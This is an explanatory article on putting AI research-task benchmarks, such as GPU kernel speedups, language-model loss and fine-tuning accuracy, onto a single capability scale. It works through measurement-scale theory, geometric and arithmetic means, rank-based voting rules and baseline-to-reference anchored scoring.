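# Putting Different AI Research Tasks on a Common Capability Scale

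## The research tasks and how each is scored

A common capability scale is a single number line on which evaluators place AI systems after testing them on different tasks. The tasks here come from AI research and development (AI R&D), the work of building and improving AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into four activities: choosing research ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Evaluators give an AI agent a piece of this work and measure the result to find out how much a machine can do alone. An agent is a large language model plus a scaffold, the software that lets the model run code, read the output and try again.

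An agent's results on different tasks have no common unit. A result may be a program that runs in 5 milliseconds, a language model with a loss of 3.3, or a model that answers 72% of a test correctly. The native score for a task is the result in its original units, before any conversion. To give an agent a single overall number, an evaluator has to combine its native scores by some rule, and different rules can rank the same agents differently.

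A computer can score the outcome of all three kinds of task below, so they leave out a good deal of research. *ResearchGym* (2026), a suite of machine-learning research problems, has the same restriction, because judging success in more subjective fields often requires experts, who are hard to supply at scale.

### Making a GPU kernel faster

Most large AI models run on a type of processor called a GPU, and a kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on it, such as multiplying two matrices. The agent receives a correct but slow version and must write one that gives the same output in less time. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) has 235 such problems, taken from 124 AI models. Each comes with a reference program in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and usually about 16 input sizes.

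The native score is runtime in milliseconds, and lower is better. There is no highest value, although Lin and colleagues stop any program after 300 seconds. The lowest value is above zero, because the chip can only calculate and move data so fast:

shortest possible runtime = the larger of (operations ÷ peak operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

For one kernel from a model called Jamba, the estimated bound is 0.06 ms. The estimate accounts for the shape of the data but not its content, so a kernel that exploits repeated values might beat it. A kernel may also never reach the bound if the chip slows down to save power. A kernel that gives wrong outputs gets no credit, however fast it is.

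Evaluators usually convert runtime into a speedup, the baseline's runtime divided by the new runtime. Going from 100 ms to 20 ms is a speedup of 5. Higher speedups are better, and the largest possible speedup depends on how slow the baseline was. Lin and colleagues compared speedup over PyTorch with the remaining distance to the hardware limit and found almost no correlation (r = 0.10 on logarithmic scales). A kernel can be ten times faster than the PyTorch version and still take more than ten times the minimum runtime possible on the hardware.

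Human experts are also an inconsistent baseline. In *KernelShift* (2026), which covers kernels for an ordinary processor rather than a GPU, expert code from two widely used libraries ran at 7–8% of the theoretical limit, and the leading agents reached two to three times that. Expert code from a third library ran at 43%, and no agent matched it. Beating the experts in the first two cases reflects how much room for improvement their code left more than how close the agent came to the limit.

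Timing noise comes from the chip's changing clock speed and from data left in its fast memory by the previous run. Lin and colleagues lock the clock, clear that memory before every measurement, and average three trials of 50 timed runs each. This much repetition is practical because a run lasts milliseconds, and measurement takes much less time than in the other two kinds of task.

Even within this one kind of task, people summarise results in several ways. *LLM4LLM* (2026) compares systems on KernelBench, an older kernel suite, by the share of kernels that are correct, the share faster than the baseline, the share at least twice as fast, and the mean and geometric mean speedups. One system, the AI CUDA Engineer, got 82% of its kernels right and beat the baseline with 61%. Its mean speedup was 1.36 and its geometric mean speedup was 1.21.

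### Lowering a model's loss

A language model reads text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its loss is a penalty for the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over N tokens:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

The loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. A model that gave probability 1 to every correct token would have a loss of 0. One that spread probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of ln 50,000, about 10.8, and one that is confidently wrong can have an arbitrarily high loss. Nobody can predict ordinary text perfectly, so the floor is somewhere above zero. Unlike the floor for a kernel, no one can calculate it from a chip's specifications.

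Training loss is measured on the text a model learned from, and validation loss on text kept out of training. A model can lower its training loss by memorising, so validation loss is the safer score. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent 12 hours, four GPUs and about 8 million documents to train a model of whatever size and design it chooses, then tests that model on 4,007 private documents. It also fixes how text is split into tokens, so that losses per token are comparable, and has the model generate text, to catch programs that read the next token before predicting it.

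Zhou and colleagues report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Their human-designed baseline reached 14.17, and the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 working through Anthropic's coding program Claude Code, reached 12.77. These perplexities correspond to losses of about 2.65 and 2.55 nats, so the same improvement is a 10% cut in perplexity but a 4% cut in loss.

Two runs of identical code end at slightly different losses because the initial weights and the order of the training data are random. Measuring this noise requires repeating the whole training run.

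Some evaluators instead fix a target loss and record how long training takes to reach it, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for risky abilities, used the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun in its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2. Skill at training language models can therefore be measured in nats in one suite and in units of time, or as a speedup, in another.

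### Fine-tuning a model to do better on a test

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and a test on which to improve the model's performance. The agent has 10 hours, one GPU and internet access, but no starter code or data. Four base models and seven tests make 28 combinations. The test subjects include school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming, function calling and medical advice.

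In one logged attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B, at writing Python functions. It found a dataset, wrote a training script, and added a filter to keep out the test questions. Its first training run, on about 203,000 examples, ran out of time at 38%. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained a model that scored 28.7%, and another run raised the score to 37.3%. The original model had scored zero. The attempt took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for using Claude. Agents normally repeat these steps, averaging 3.8 training runs and 13.8 evaluations per attempt across the 1,338 attempts in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026).

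The native score is usually accuracy, the percentage of correct answers, so it ranges from 0 to 100 and higher is better. Base models often fail to answer in the required format, so they can score below the 25% expected from blind guessing on a test with four options. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the base models, scores 8.5% on the graduate science test GPQA. An agent could raise that score by about 16 points by teaching the model the format without teaching it any science. The scores for creative writing and medical advice are percentages but not accuracies. Rank and colleagues use another AI model to judge these answers, and the writing score depends on a comparison with a fixed rival model.

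The base models average 7.5% across the suite, and the versions their developers fine-tuned for release average 51.1%. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in March 2026, reached 23.2%. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 32.9% under the same protocol.

This is the noisiest of the three kinds of task. A test with 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 points when the true accuracy is near 50%, and variation between the agent's runs adds far more. Over three runs of the function-calling task, GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8% with a standard deviation of 50.8 points. On a scale of 0 to 100, a spread that large means some attempts succeeded and others failed outright. Over the whole suite, the standard deviation of the model's average score was only 2.5 points.

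### Budgets and best-of-several scoring

A native score means little without its budget, which includes time, hardware, tokens and money. Zhou and colleagues allow 4 to 12 hours and one to sixteen GPUs, depending on the task, and for one task they also cap the tokens that the agent may use in testing its program. They do not equalise spending, and model fees for their six tasks came to $425 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $4.36 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the configuration that scored best among the open-weight models. One run of Rank and colleagues' suite costs from under $35 to about $910 in model fees, plus up to $840 in GPU rental.

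Model rankings can depend on the time budget. In *Infrathon* (2026), a suite of long tasks in speeding up AI infrastructure, rankings varied with the time allowed, and 135 of 150 runs were still improving in their second half. Rankings at four hours and at forty hours may therefore differ and both be correct.

Some evaluators average an agent's scores over several attempts, while others keep the best score, which tends to rise with the number of attempts. Suppose an agent's fine-tuned models score 56% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points and normally distributed results. The best of ten attempts will then score about 64% on average, with no change in the agent. For kernels, keeping the best is often reasonable, since an engineer can run all ten and use the fastest. Lin and colleagues built their baselines this way, letting several agents work in rounds and selecting the fastest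 valid kernel. But if the attempts differ only through measurement noise, the best score reflects luck and will shrink when somebody measures it again.

To measure a model's time horizon, METR instead estimates the model's chance of success on each task from six independent runs, under token and time limits, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes with a stated probability.

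### Who wants one number

Current suites mix these tasks with others. The suite by Zhou and colleagues has six tasks, from training a language model to managing a cluster of 16 GPUs, and reports a single average, with the human-built solution scored as 1 on every task. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) takes 20 tasks from 17 machine-learning papers and uses a form of anchored scoring, placing each result on a scale from the weakest valid solution to the best published human one. Anthropic lists six tasks in the internal research suite it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, including kernels, language-model training and a novel compiler.

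People use the resulting index in three ways. One is to rank models. Zhou and colleagues rank 11 agents, with Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1.25 and the other ten averaging 0.60.

Another task is tracking progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses four measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale estimated from many benchmarks, and shows a clear acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's own index had become 1.9 times faster since October 2025, but cautioned that the cause was uncertain.

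The remaining use is deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, such as the ability to automate AI research, at which stricter safeguards should apply. Chan and colleagues wrote their proposals for researchers, companies designing safety frameworks, and policymakers, who may need to set regulatory thresholds. METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, relying mainly on the speedrun result and on information from Anthropic. It thought full automation of AI R&D unlikely, but was unsure.

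These uses require different things of a score. A ranking requires only the correct order. A claim that progress is 1.9 times faster also requires a one-point gain to mean the same at the bottom of the scale as at the top. A threshold requires the scale to be accurate at that point, and errors elsewhere hardly matter.

### Two models and three tasks

Real results show how quickly the difficulty arises. *RSP Evaluations*, a web summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, has these figures for three models:

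| Task and measure | Better | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, best speedup | Higher | 252× | 190× | 399× |
| Time series forecasting, mean squared error | Lower | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Language-model training, average speedup | Higher | 17× | 34× | 52× |
| Control of a four-legged robot, highest score | Higher | 19.48 | 20.96 | 30.87 |
| Novel compiler, pass rate | Higher | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |

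Mythos Preview leads in every row of the table, so any scoring rule that gives higher scores to better results will rank it first. The order of the two Opus models can depend on the rule, because Opus 4.5 is ahead on three tasks and Opus 4.6 on two, one of them by a factor of two. The table also mixes best results with averages.

In an invented example, two models, A and B, each attempt one task of each kind under the same budget. Each task has a baseline, which is the result the model starts with, and a reference, which is a good solution by a human expert.

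| Task | Unit | Better | Baseline | Reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel runtime | ms | Lower | 100 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Validation loss | nats | Lower | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Test accuracy | % | Higher | 40 | 80 | 56 | 72 |

Model A's kernel is four times as fast as the expert's, while Model B's is only as fast as the expert's. On the other two tasks, B scores close to the expert and A scores closer to the baseline. Which model is more capable?

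## Which averages survive a change of units

The simplest way to compare models A and B is to average each model's results, here runtime and validation loss, where lower is better. A has a runtime of 5 ms and a loss of 3.8 nats, which average 4.4. B has 20 ms and 3.3 nats, which average 11.65, so A is ahead. If we express the same runtimes in seconds, A averages 1.90 and B averages 1.66, so B is ahead.

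No evaluator would publish that average, but more carefully constructed averages can fail in the same way. Psychologists and other social scientists developed much of the theory for identifying which averages fail. Environmental economists extended it because an index of water quality may have to combine kilograms of pollutant with degrees of temperature.

### Scale types and meaningful statements

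In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether it is possible to measure human sensation. After seven years its members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" means. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that there are several kinds of measurement scale, and that they differ in their admissible transformations, which are the changes to the numbers that preserve the information they carry.

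| Scale type | Admissible transformations | Example | What survives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Numbers on football shirts | Whether two things are the same |
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Hardness of minerals | Which is greater |
| Interval | x → ax + b, with a > 0 | Temperature in Celsius | Which difference is greater |
| Ratio | x → ax, with a > 0 | Mass | How many times greater |
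| Absolute | None | A count of people | The number itself |

Stevens listed the first four scale types. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, give counting as an example of an absolute scale and age as an example of a ratio scale. People can express age in years or months, but its zero is fixed at birth.

A statement about numbers is meaningful, in the technical sense, if no admissible transformation, such as a change of units, can change whether it is true. Roberts, in *Measurement of Pollution*, credits this definition to Suppes and Zinnes, whose *Basic Measurement Theory* has a section on the problem. "Today was five per cent hotter than yesterday" is meaningless because it can be true in Fahrenheit and false in Celsius. "I weigh 1,000 times what the Statue of Liberty weighs" is meaningful because it stays false when pounds are converted to kilograms.

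The same test applies to averages. Roberts imagines experts who rate the loudness of machines from 1 (quiet) to 5 (extremely loud). One group of machines gets 5, 3 and 1, an average of 3, and another gets 4, 4 and 2, an average of 3.33. If only the order of the ratings matters, the labels 30, 40, 65, 75 and 100 would serve just as well as 1 to 5. With those labels, the averages become 65 and 63.33, so the first group now has the higher average. The second group has the higher median under any labels that keep the same order.

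Stevens did not want to ban averages of ordinal data. He thought they often led to fruitful results and were wrong only to the extent that the steps on the scale were unequal. That defence is fair when the steps are roughly equal, but nobody knows what "roughly equal" would mean across research tasks when one is measured in milliseconds and another in nats.

### What kind of scale each native score is

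Runtime is measured on a ratio scale. Zero milliseconds means no time at all, and B's kernel takes four times as long as A's in any unit.

Speedup behaves as a ratio scale with the baseline as its unit, rather than as an absolute scale. Dividing milliseconds by milliseconds leaves a number without a physical unit, but choosing a different baseline multiplies every speedup on that task by the same factor. In the invented example, A's speedup is 20 over the baseline and 4 over the expert's kernel, while B's is 5 and 1, so A is ahead by a factor of four either way.

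Loss per token is harder to classify because its unit depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, as well as on the choice of nats or bits. Going from nats to bits is an ordinary change of unit that divides every loss by ln 2, about 0.69. To see the tokenizer's effect, suppose a model's total loss on a passage of 1,200 characters is 960 nats. If the tokenizer cuts the passage into 300 tokens, the loss is 3.2 nats per token, and if it cuts it into 240, the loss is 4.0 for the same quality of prediction. Losses per token from models with different tokenizers are therefore in different units. Dividing by characters instead gives 0.8 nats per character in both cases.

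The zero of the loss scale is open to dispute. Measuring from a loss of zero would make loss a ratio scale, but even the best possible model would have a higher loss than that on ordinary text. An evaluator may care only about the loss a better model could avoid, which means subtracting this minimum, called the irreducible loss. If the irreducible loss is 2.0 nats, Model A has 1.8 nats of avoidable loss and Model B has 1.3, a ratio of 1.4. If it is 3.0 nats, they have 0.8 and 0.3, a ratio of 2.7. The difference is 0.5 nats in both cases. Since nobody knows the irreducible loss exactly, evaluators can compare differences in avoidable loss but not ratios, so loss is better treated as an interval scale for this purpose.

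Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so these problems take a different form. Subtracting a constant from the loss divides the perplexity by a constant, so an unknown loss floor does not affect ratios of perplexity. Changing the tokenizer does affect these ratios, because it raises the perplexity to a power.

Accuracy is the metric whose scale type is most open to interpretation. It is an absolute scale when used as a count of correct answers on a fixed test, but it may be only ordinal as a measure of skill, because going from 40% to 50% may take less skill than going from 89% to 99%. Its ratios also depend on whether an evaluator compares correct answers or errors. Model B's accuracy is 1.3 times Model A's (72% against 56%), but A's error rate is 1.6 times B's (44% against 28%). Whether a statistical model can convert such scores into a measure of latent ability with equal intervals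 is a separate dispute.

These disagreements are partly about what the numbers are for. Stevens identified a scale's type by asking which transformations leave numbers that can still be used for everything they were used for before. An engineer paying for computing time and an evaluator estimating research skill can need different things from the same runtimes.

### Two kernels and two averages

Even with nothing but runtimes, an average can depend on an arbitrary choice. Fleming and Wallace described the problem in 1986 for summaries of computer benchmarks, where it is common to divide every result by that of a base machine. Suppose two models each write two kernels:

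| | Kernel 1 | Kernel 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (ms) | 10 | 40 | 25 | 20 |
| Model 2 (ms) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Model 2 ÷ Model 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Model 1 ÷ Model 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 1 |

With Model 1 as the base, its runtime ratios are both 1 and Model 2's average 1.25, so Model 2 looks 25% slower. Switching the base to Model 2 makes Model 1 look 25% slower instead. The arithmetic mean of runtime ratios therefore favors the base model. Averaging speedups favors the other model, which looks 25% faster.

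Dividing runtimes by a base model's runtimes changes how much weight each kernel gets in the average. When Model 1 is the base, the evaluator divides kernel 1 runtimes by 10 and kernel 2 runtimes by 40, so a millisecond on kernel 1 counts four times as much as a millisecond on kernel 2. When Model 2 is the base, a millisecond counts the same on both.

The geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n numbers, gives a tie with either base. If a change of units multiplies the scores on the two kernels by a₁ and a₂, then

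√(a₁x₁ × a₂x₂) = √(a₁a₂) × √(x₁x₂)

If the scores on two tasks are multiplied by a₁ and a₂, every model's geometric mean is multiplied by √(a₁a₂), so the models' order cannot change. According to a theorem in *Determining merged relative scores*, a continuous rule for combining positive scores keeps the models in the same order when each task's scores are rescaled separately only if its result is determined by a product of powers, x₁^c₁ × x₂^c₂ × … × xₙ^cₙ. The ordinary geometric mean uses equal powers, but the theorem doesn't require this, so the evaluator has to choose them.

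Two models that tie on the geometric mean may still differ in how well they serve a particular program. A program that runs each kernel once takes 50 ms with Model 1's kernels and 40 ms with Model 2's, so Model 2 is better. If the program runs kernel 1 three times for each run of kernel 2, the totals are 70 ms and 80 ms, and Model 1 is better. Adding raw runtimes is meaningful when they are all in the same unit, and the total shows which model's kernels make the program faster, which the geometric mean does not. But it requires knowing how often each kernel runs, and a suite built to measure research ability usually isn't based on a particular program.

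A shared unit also doesn't guarantee that equal amounts matter equally. Roberts describes an early air pollution index that added up the mass of every pollutant. On that index, carbon monoxide made up over half of all pollution. The conclusion was meaningful, since it held in both grams and pounds. But a given mass of carbon monoxide does far less harm than the same mass of nitrogen oxides, and US standards allowed 7,800 units of carbon monoxide and 330 of nitrogen oxides. Once researchers weighted each pollutant by its harm, carbon monoxide's share fell to just over 2%.

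### Which indices are meaningful

Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, worked out which ways of combining variables are meaningful for each type of scale. They wrote about pollution, but the mathematics applies to any list of scores. Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, summarises the results. The index must be continuous, so that a tiny change in a score cannot make it jump, and it must not fall when scores improve. The main cases are these:

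| Scores being combined | Changes the ranking must survive | Meaningful index |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio scales, unrelated units | Each variable multiplied by its own factor | Weighted geometric mean |
| Ratio scales, common unit | All variables multiplied by one factor | Many, including arithmetic and geometric means |
| Interval scales, common unit, separate zeros | One factor for all, a separate constant for each | Weighted arithmetic mean |
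| Interval scales, unrelated units | A separate factor and constant for each | One variable alone |
| Interval and ratio scales together, unrelated units | As above, with no constant for the ratio scales | One variable alone |

The geometric mean requires positive scores, and the evaluator supplies the weights in every row. An index that follows only one variable is called "dictatorial", a term from voting theory. It barely counts as an index, and even it is ruled out if the evaluator requires that an improvement on any task raise the total.

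Averaging temperatures in mixed units can make a rise look like a fall. In an example from *Indikatoren der Umweltqualität* (2003), Berlin warms from 20°C to 30°C over two weeks while New York cools from 81.5°F to 64.4°F. The average of these numbers falls from 50.75 to 47.2. With both cities in Celsius, the average rises from 23.75 to 24, and it also rises with both in Fahrenheit. The arithmetic mean works when both cities use the same unit because a degree is then the same size in each.

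Two models and two tasks are enough to show why, without a common unit, no index better than a single task's score survives a change of units. Suppose A wins task 1 and B wins task 2. On an interval scale, a transformation ax + b can move any two scores to any other two in the same order. Scores of 56 and 72 can become 0 and 1, or 71 and 72. Changing each task's units separately can therefore turn a narrow win on either task into a wide one, so a meaningful index must rank the two models the same way whenever A wins task 1 and B wins task 2, whatever the margins.

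Suppose A beats B on task 1 and loses on task 2. If the index ranks A higher, the slightest win on task 1 outweighs any loss on task 2. If it ranks B higher, task 2 outweighs task 1 in the same way. The index cannot always rank them equal, because A could improve a little on both tasks, still win one and lose the other, and so still tie with B, even though the improved A has to rank above the old one. If A ranks higher, the index also cannot use task 2 only to break ties on task 1, because it would then jump at the point where the tie begins, so it has to depend on task 1 alone.

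On a ratio scale, changing the units doesn't change the ratio between two scores, so an index can balance a fourfold advantage on one task against a fourfold disadvantage on another.

### Why some claim of comparability is unavoidable

A suite of research tasks falls in the last row of the table if its kernel runtimes are on a ratio scale and its training losses have an unknown floor. The ranking of two models, A and B, can then depend on which floor the evaluator subtracts from the losses. Without subtraction, the product of runtime and loss is 19 for A and 66 for B, so A is well ahead. With a floor of 3.0 nats, the products are 4.0 and 6.0, and A still leads. With a floor of 3.15 nats, they are 3.25 and 3.0, and B leads. Either floor is possible because the expert's model reached 3.2 nats, and the geometric mean can't be used to choose between them.

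The choice between loss and perplexity causes the same problem, even without an unknown floor. Suppose one model has losses of 1.0 and 4.0 nats on two texts and another has 2.0 and 2.9. The first model is better by the geometric mean of the losses (2.0 against 2.4), but the second is better by the geometric mean of the perplexities (11.6 against 12.2). Advice to use the geometric mean therefore needs to specify which quantity to average.

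To combine such tasks, an evaluator needs a fact or judgement, not contained in the native scores, about how much a gain on one task is worth relative to a gain on another. Sometimes science supplies this conversion rate. Phosphorus and nitrogen both over-fertilise lakes, and Welsch reports that a tonne of nitrogen has about a tenth of the effect of a tonne of phosphorus, so their effects can be added meaningfully in any units. AI research tasks have no agreed conversion rate. An evaluator can assert one by using anchors, which treat the distance from baseline to reference as equal on every task.

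The geometric mean with equal weights also treats halving the runtime of one kernel as worth the same as halving that of another, because its logarithm is the average of the logarithms of the scores. This may be reasonable for two matrix multiplications. It is less reasonable if one kernel was written carelessly and the other is already near the hardware limit, because halving the runtime of the first takes minutes and halving that of the second may be impossible.

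Some evaluators derive the exchange rate from the results instead of choosing one. For instance, they score the best model on each task as 1 and the worst as 0, or divide each task's scores by their standard deviation. Welsch objects that the best result, the worst result and the standard deviation can all change with new observations. A model's score could then fall because somebody tested a different model. Fixed reference values avoid this, although Welsch considers the choice of those values also arbitrary.

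### Falling back on ranks

An evaluator who doubts all these exchange rates can use only the order of the models on each task. Increasing transformations don't change ranks, so the order is the same whether the score is loss or perplexity. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), which proposes applying voting rules to benchmarks, argues for this approach because ranking needs only a preference for one system over another, whereas averaging assumes comparable scores.

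The best-known rule is the Borda count, in which a model gets a point for every model it beats on a task. B beats A on two tasks out of three, so B leads 2 to 1. Adding two more models, C and D, can reverse that order. Suppose their kernels are slower than A's but faster than B's, and they do worse than both on the other two tasks. A then gets 3 points for its kernel and 2 on each of the other tasks, for a total of 7, while B gets 0, 3 and 3, for a total of 6. A's and B's own results haven't changed, and C and D both finish behind them.

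The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule based on rankings can avoid every defect of this kind. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate his theorem with tasks as voters and models as candidates. With three or more models, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule produces a consistent overall ranking for every possible combination of rankings on the tasks.
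- If one model beats another on every task, it ranks higher overall.
- No single task always decides the overall order.
- The order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each task, not on which other models took part.

The theorem is closely related to the result for interval scales with unrelated units. In both cases, two models can be compared only by which one did better on each task.

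The Borda count breaks the last condition with real models. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 language models on a history test by accuracy, speed and length of answer. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them, moved Claude 3 Opus from above GPT-3.5 to below it. The researchers found such flips in 44 of 57 subjects. Deciding each pair of models by majority vote among the measures stops other models from affecting the result, but it can produce a circle. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. Gordienko and colleagues found such circles in 51 of the 57 subjects when they searched across sets of three measures.

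For a fixed list of candidates, Welsch considers the condition about other models fairly unimportant, since no models will be added. The condition matters more for an index that tracks progress, because new models are added every month and each could reorder the old ones.

Arrow's theorem also covers combinations of rankings that may never occur in practice. Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting gives a consistent order if the rankings are single-peaked. Rankings are single-peaked if all the models fit on one line where each measure has a peak, and models do worse on that measure the further they are from its peak. The rankings met this condition for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures. If models rank in mostly the same order across research tasks, ranks may work well enough, but then the choice of rule for combining them hardly matters.

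Zhang and Hardt measured how stability falls as tasks disagree more. They took seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use ranks, and gave each a diversity value from 0, where all tasks rank the models identically, to 1, where the rankings look random. Then they searched for harmless changes that would disturb the overall order as much as possible. For the rank-based benchmarks, the change was to add weaker models to the top fifth. For the averaging ones, it was to replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones. If a share α of the answers stays intact, and random answers would give a score of p, a score s becomes

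αs + (1 − α)p

This is an interval-scale transformation, and it leaves the expected order of the models on that task unchanged.

More diverse benchmarks were less stable. The correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that changed order was 0.96 for the averaging benchmarks and 0.61 for the rank-based ones. The worst change reversed 54% of pairs on OpenLLM, which has a diversity of 0.82, and 12% on SuperGLUE, which has a diversity of 0.13. A deliberate search found these worst cases and could randomise up to 99% of a task's answers, so ordinary use should reverse fewer pairs. But with at least half the answers intact on every task, one OpenLLM model could still move by 45% of the length of the table. An index of AI research ability needs varied tasks to cover the work, so it is likely to be relatively unstable.

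The main objection to ranks is that they discard the size of every difference. If Model B's kernel took 5.1 ms instead of 20 ms, the Borda count would be the same. On Anthropic's five tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 beats Opus 4.6 by three to two, but it wins on forecasting by under 2% and loses on language-model training by a factor of two. A geometric mean of the five ratios puts Opus 4.6 ahead by about 9%, though it assumes that the robot-control score has a true zero. Ranks also count small gaps as full wins, even though small gaps are the most likely to be noise. Finally, ranks can't show progress that all models share, because the ranking would stay the same if every model became twice as good.

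Ranks still assume that tasks are comparable, since a Borda count treats one place on the kernel task as worth one place on the accuracy task. Where no exchange rate between tasks is defensible, Welsch suggests computing many indices, with different normalisations and averaging rules, and reporting how often each verdict comes up. These indices would disagree about which of the two Opus models is better.

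## Scoring between a baseline and a reference solution

Ranks show who won each task but not by how much. Anchored scores keep the size of the win. The evaluator picks two results on each task as anchors, usually the code the agent starts with and a good solution by a human expert, and records how far each model got from one towards the other. With f for the lower anchor, h for the upper anchor and s for the model's native score, the anchored score is

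z = (s − f) / (h − f)

The baseline scores 0 and the reference scores 1. A model that beats the reference scores above 1, unless the evaluator caps scores at 1. The formula also works when lower is better, because an improvement then makes both differences negative. Model A lowered the loss from 4.0 to 3.8 nats on a task where the expert reference reached 3.2, so it scores (−0.2)/(−0.8), or 0.25.

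The best-known early use was in video games. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained a program to play Atari games. Raw scores aren't comparable between games, so they reported each result on a scale with random play at 0% and a human tester at 100%. This became known as the human-normalised score. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) adapts it to Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, with a scale that runs from a submission that does nothing to the threshold for a gold medal.

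### Which changes of unit cancel out

Suppose a change of unit turns every score x on a task into ax + b. The anchors change too, and the anchored score stays the same:

((as + b) − (af + b)) / ((ah + b) − (af + b)) = a(s − f) / a(h − f) = z

Converting milliseconds to seconds or nats to bits therefore doesn't change the score. Subtracting an irreducible loss doesn't change it either, so the evaluator no longer needs to know the floor that made the geometric mean ambiguous. The factor a can be negative, so counting errors gives the same score as counting correct answers. For example, Model A's accuracy of 56% is 0.4 of the way from 40% to 80%, and its error rate of 44% is 0.4 of the way from 60% to 20%.

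The anchors add information that creates a common unit, the distance from baseline to reference. This scoring is therefore consistent with the theorem that interval scales with unrelated units have no meaningful index beyond a single variable.

Reciprocals and logarithms do not cancel. The speedup is f/s, so the anchored speedup is

(f/s − 1) / (f/h − 1) = z × (h/s)

where z is the anchored runtime. The multiplier h/s is below 1 for a kernel slower than the expert's and above 1 for a faster one. Taking the logarithm of the speedup gives a different score again, ln(f/s) / ln(f/h). With a baseline of 100 ms and a reference of 20 ms, a 50 ms kernel scores 0.63 on runtime, 0.43 on log speedup and 0.25 on speedup. The three versions agree only at the anchors.

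Replacing loss with perplexity also changes the scores nonlinearly, though the effect is smaller here. Model A's score on the language-model task rises from 0.25 to 0.33, and Model B's rises from 0.88 to 0.91.

### The weight each task receives

A plain average of anchored scores looks as if it treats every task equally. For n tasks, the difference between the averages of models A and B is

(1/n) × [(A₁ − B₁)/(h₁ − f₁) + … + (Aₙ − Bₙ)/(hₙ − fₙ)]

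where A₁ and B₁ are their native scores on task 1. Each task's native scores thus get a weight proportional to 1/(h − f). In the invented example, the distances between the anchors are 80 ms, 0.8 nats and 40 percentage points, so the average treats 1 ms as worth 0.01 nats or half a percentage point. Nobody decided on that exchange rate. It follows from how slow the starting kernel was and how good the experts were.

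A task counts for more when its anchors are close together. If the expert on the accuracy task had reached only 44%, Model A would score 4 and Model B would score 8, and that task would outweigh the others. The tasks on which the expert improved least over the baseline would then have the most influence.

Halving the distance between the baseline and the reference solution changes a task's weight as much as doubling its scores. *What are the best systems?* (2022) reports a simulation in which doubling one task's scores produced an error of more than 90% in the ranking by averages but did not change a ranking built from per-task ranks.

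Some evaluators guard against narrow gaps between the baseline and the reference. *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 36 research and engineering tasks, requires the reference to beat the baseline by a clear margin, typically at least tenfold on software-speedup tasks. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) scores a model by how much of the gap it closes between a baseline model and a panel of human solutions. If less than 0.10 of the scale remains above the baseline model's score, the benchmark instead uses the difference between the two models' scores, capped at 0.10 in either direction.

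### Models A and B under different metrics

Whether A or B is more capable now depends on how we treat the kernel. A scores 0.25 on loss and 0.40 on accuracy, and B scores 0.875 and 0.80. These scores stay the same in every comparison below.

| Kernel metric | Kernel reference | A's kernel score | B's kernel score | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime | 20 ms | 1.19 | 1.00 | 0.61 | **0.89** |
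| Speedup | 20 ms | 4.75 | 1.00 | **1.80** | 0.89 |
| Log speedup | 20 ms | 1.86 | 1.00 | 0.84 | **0.89** |
| Log speedup | 50 ms | 4.32 | 2.32 | **1.66** | 1.33 |

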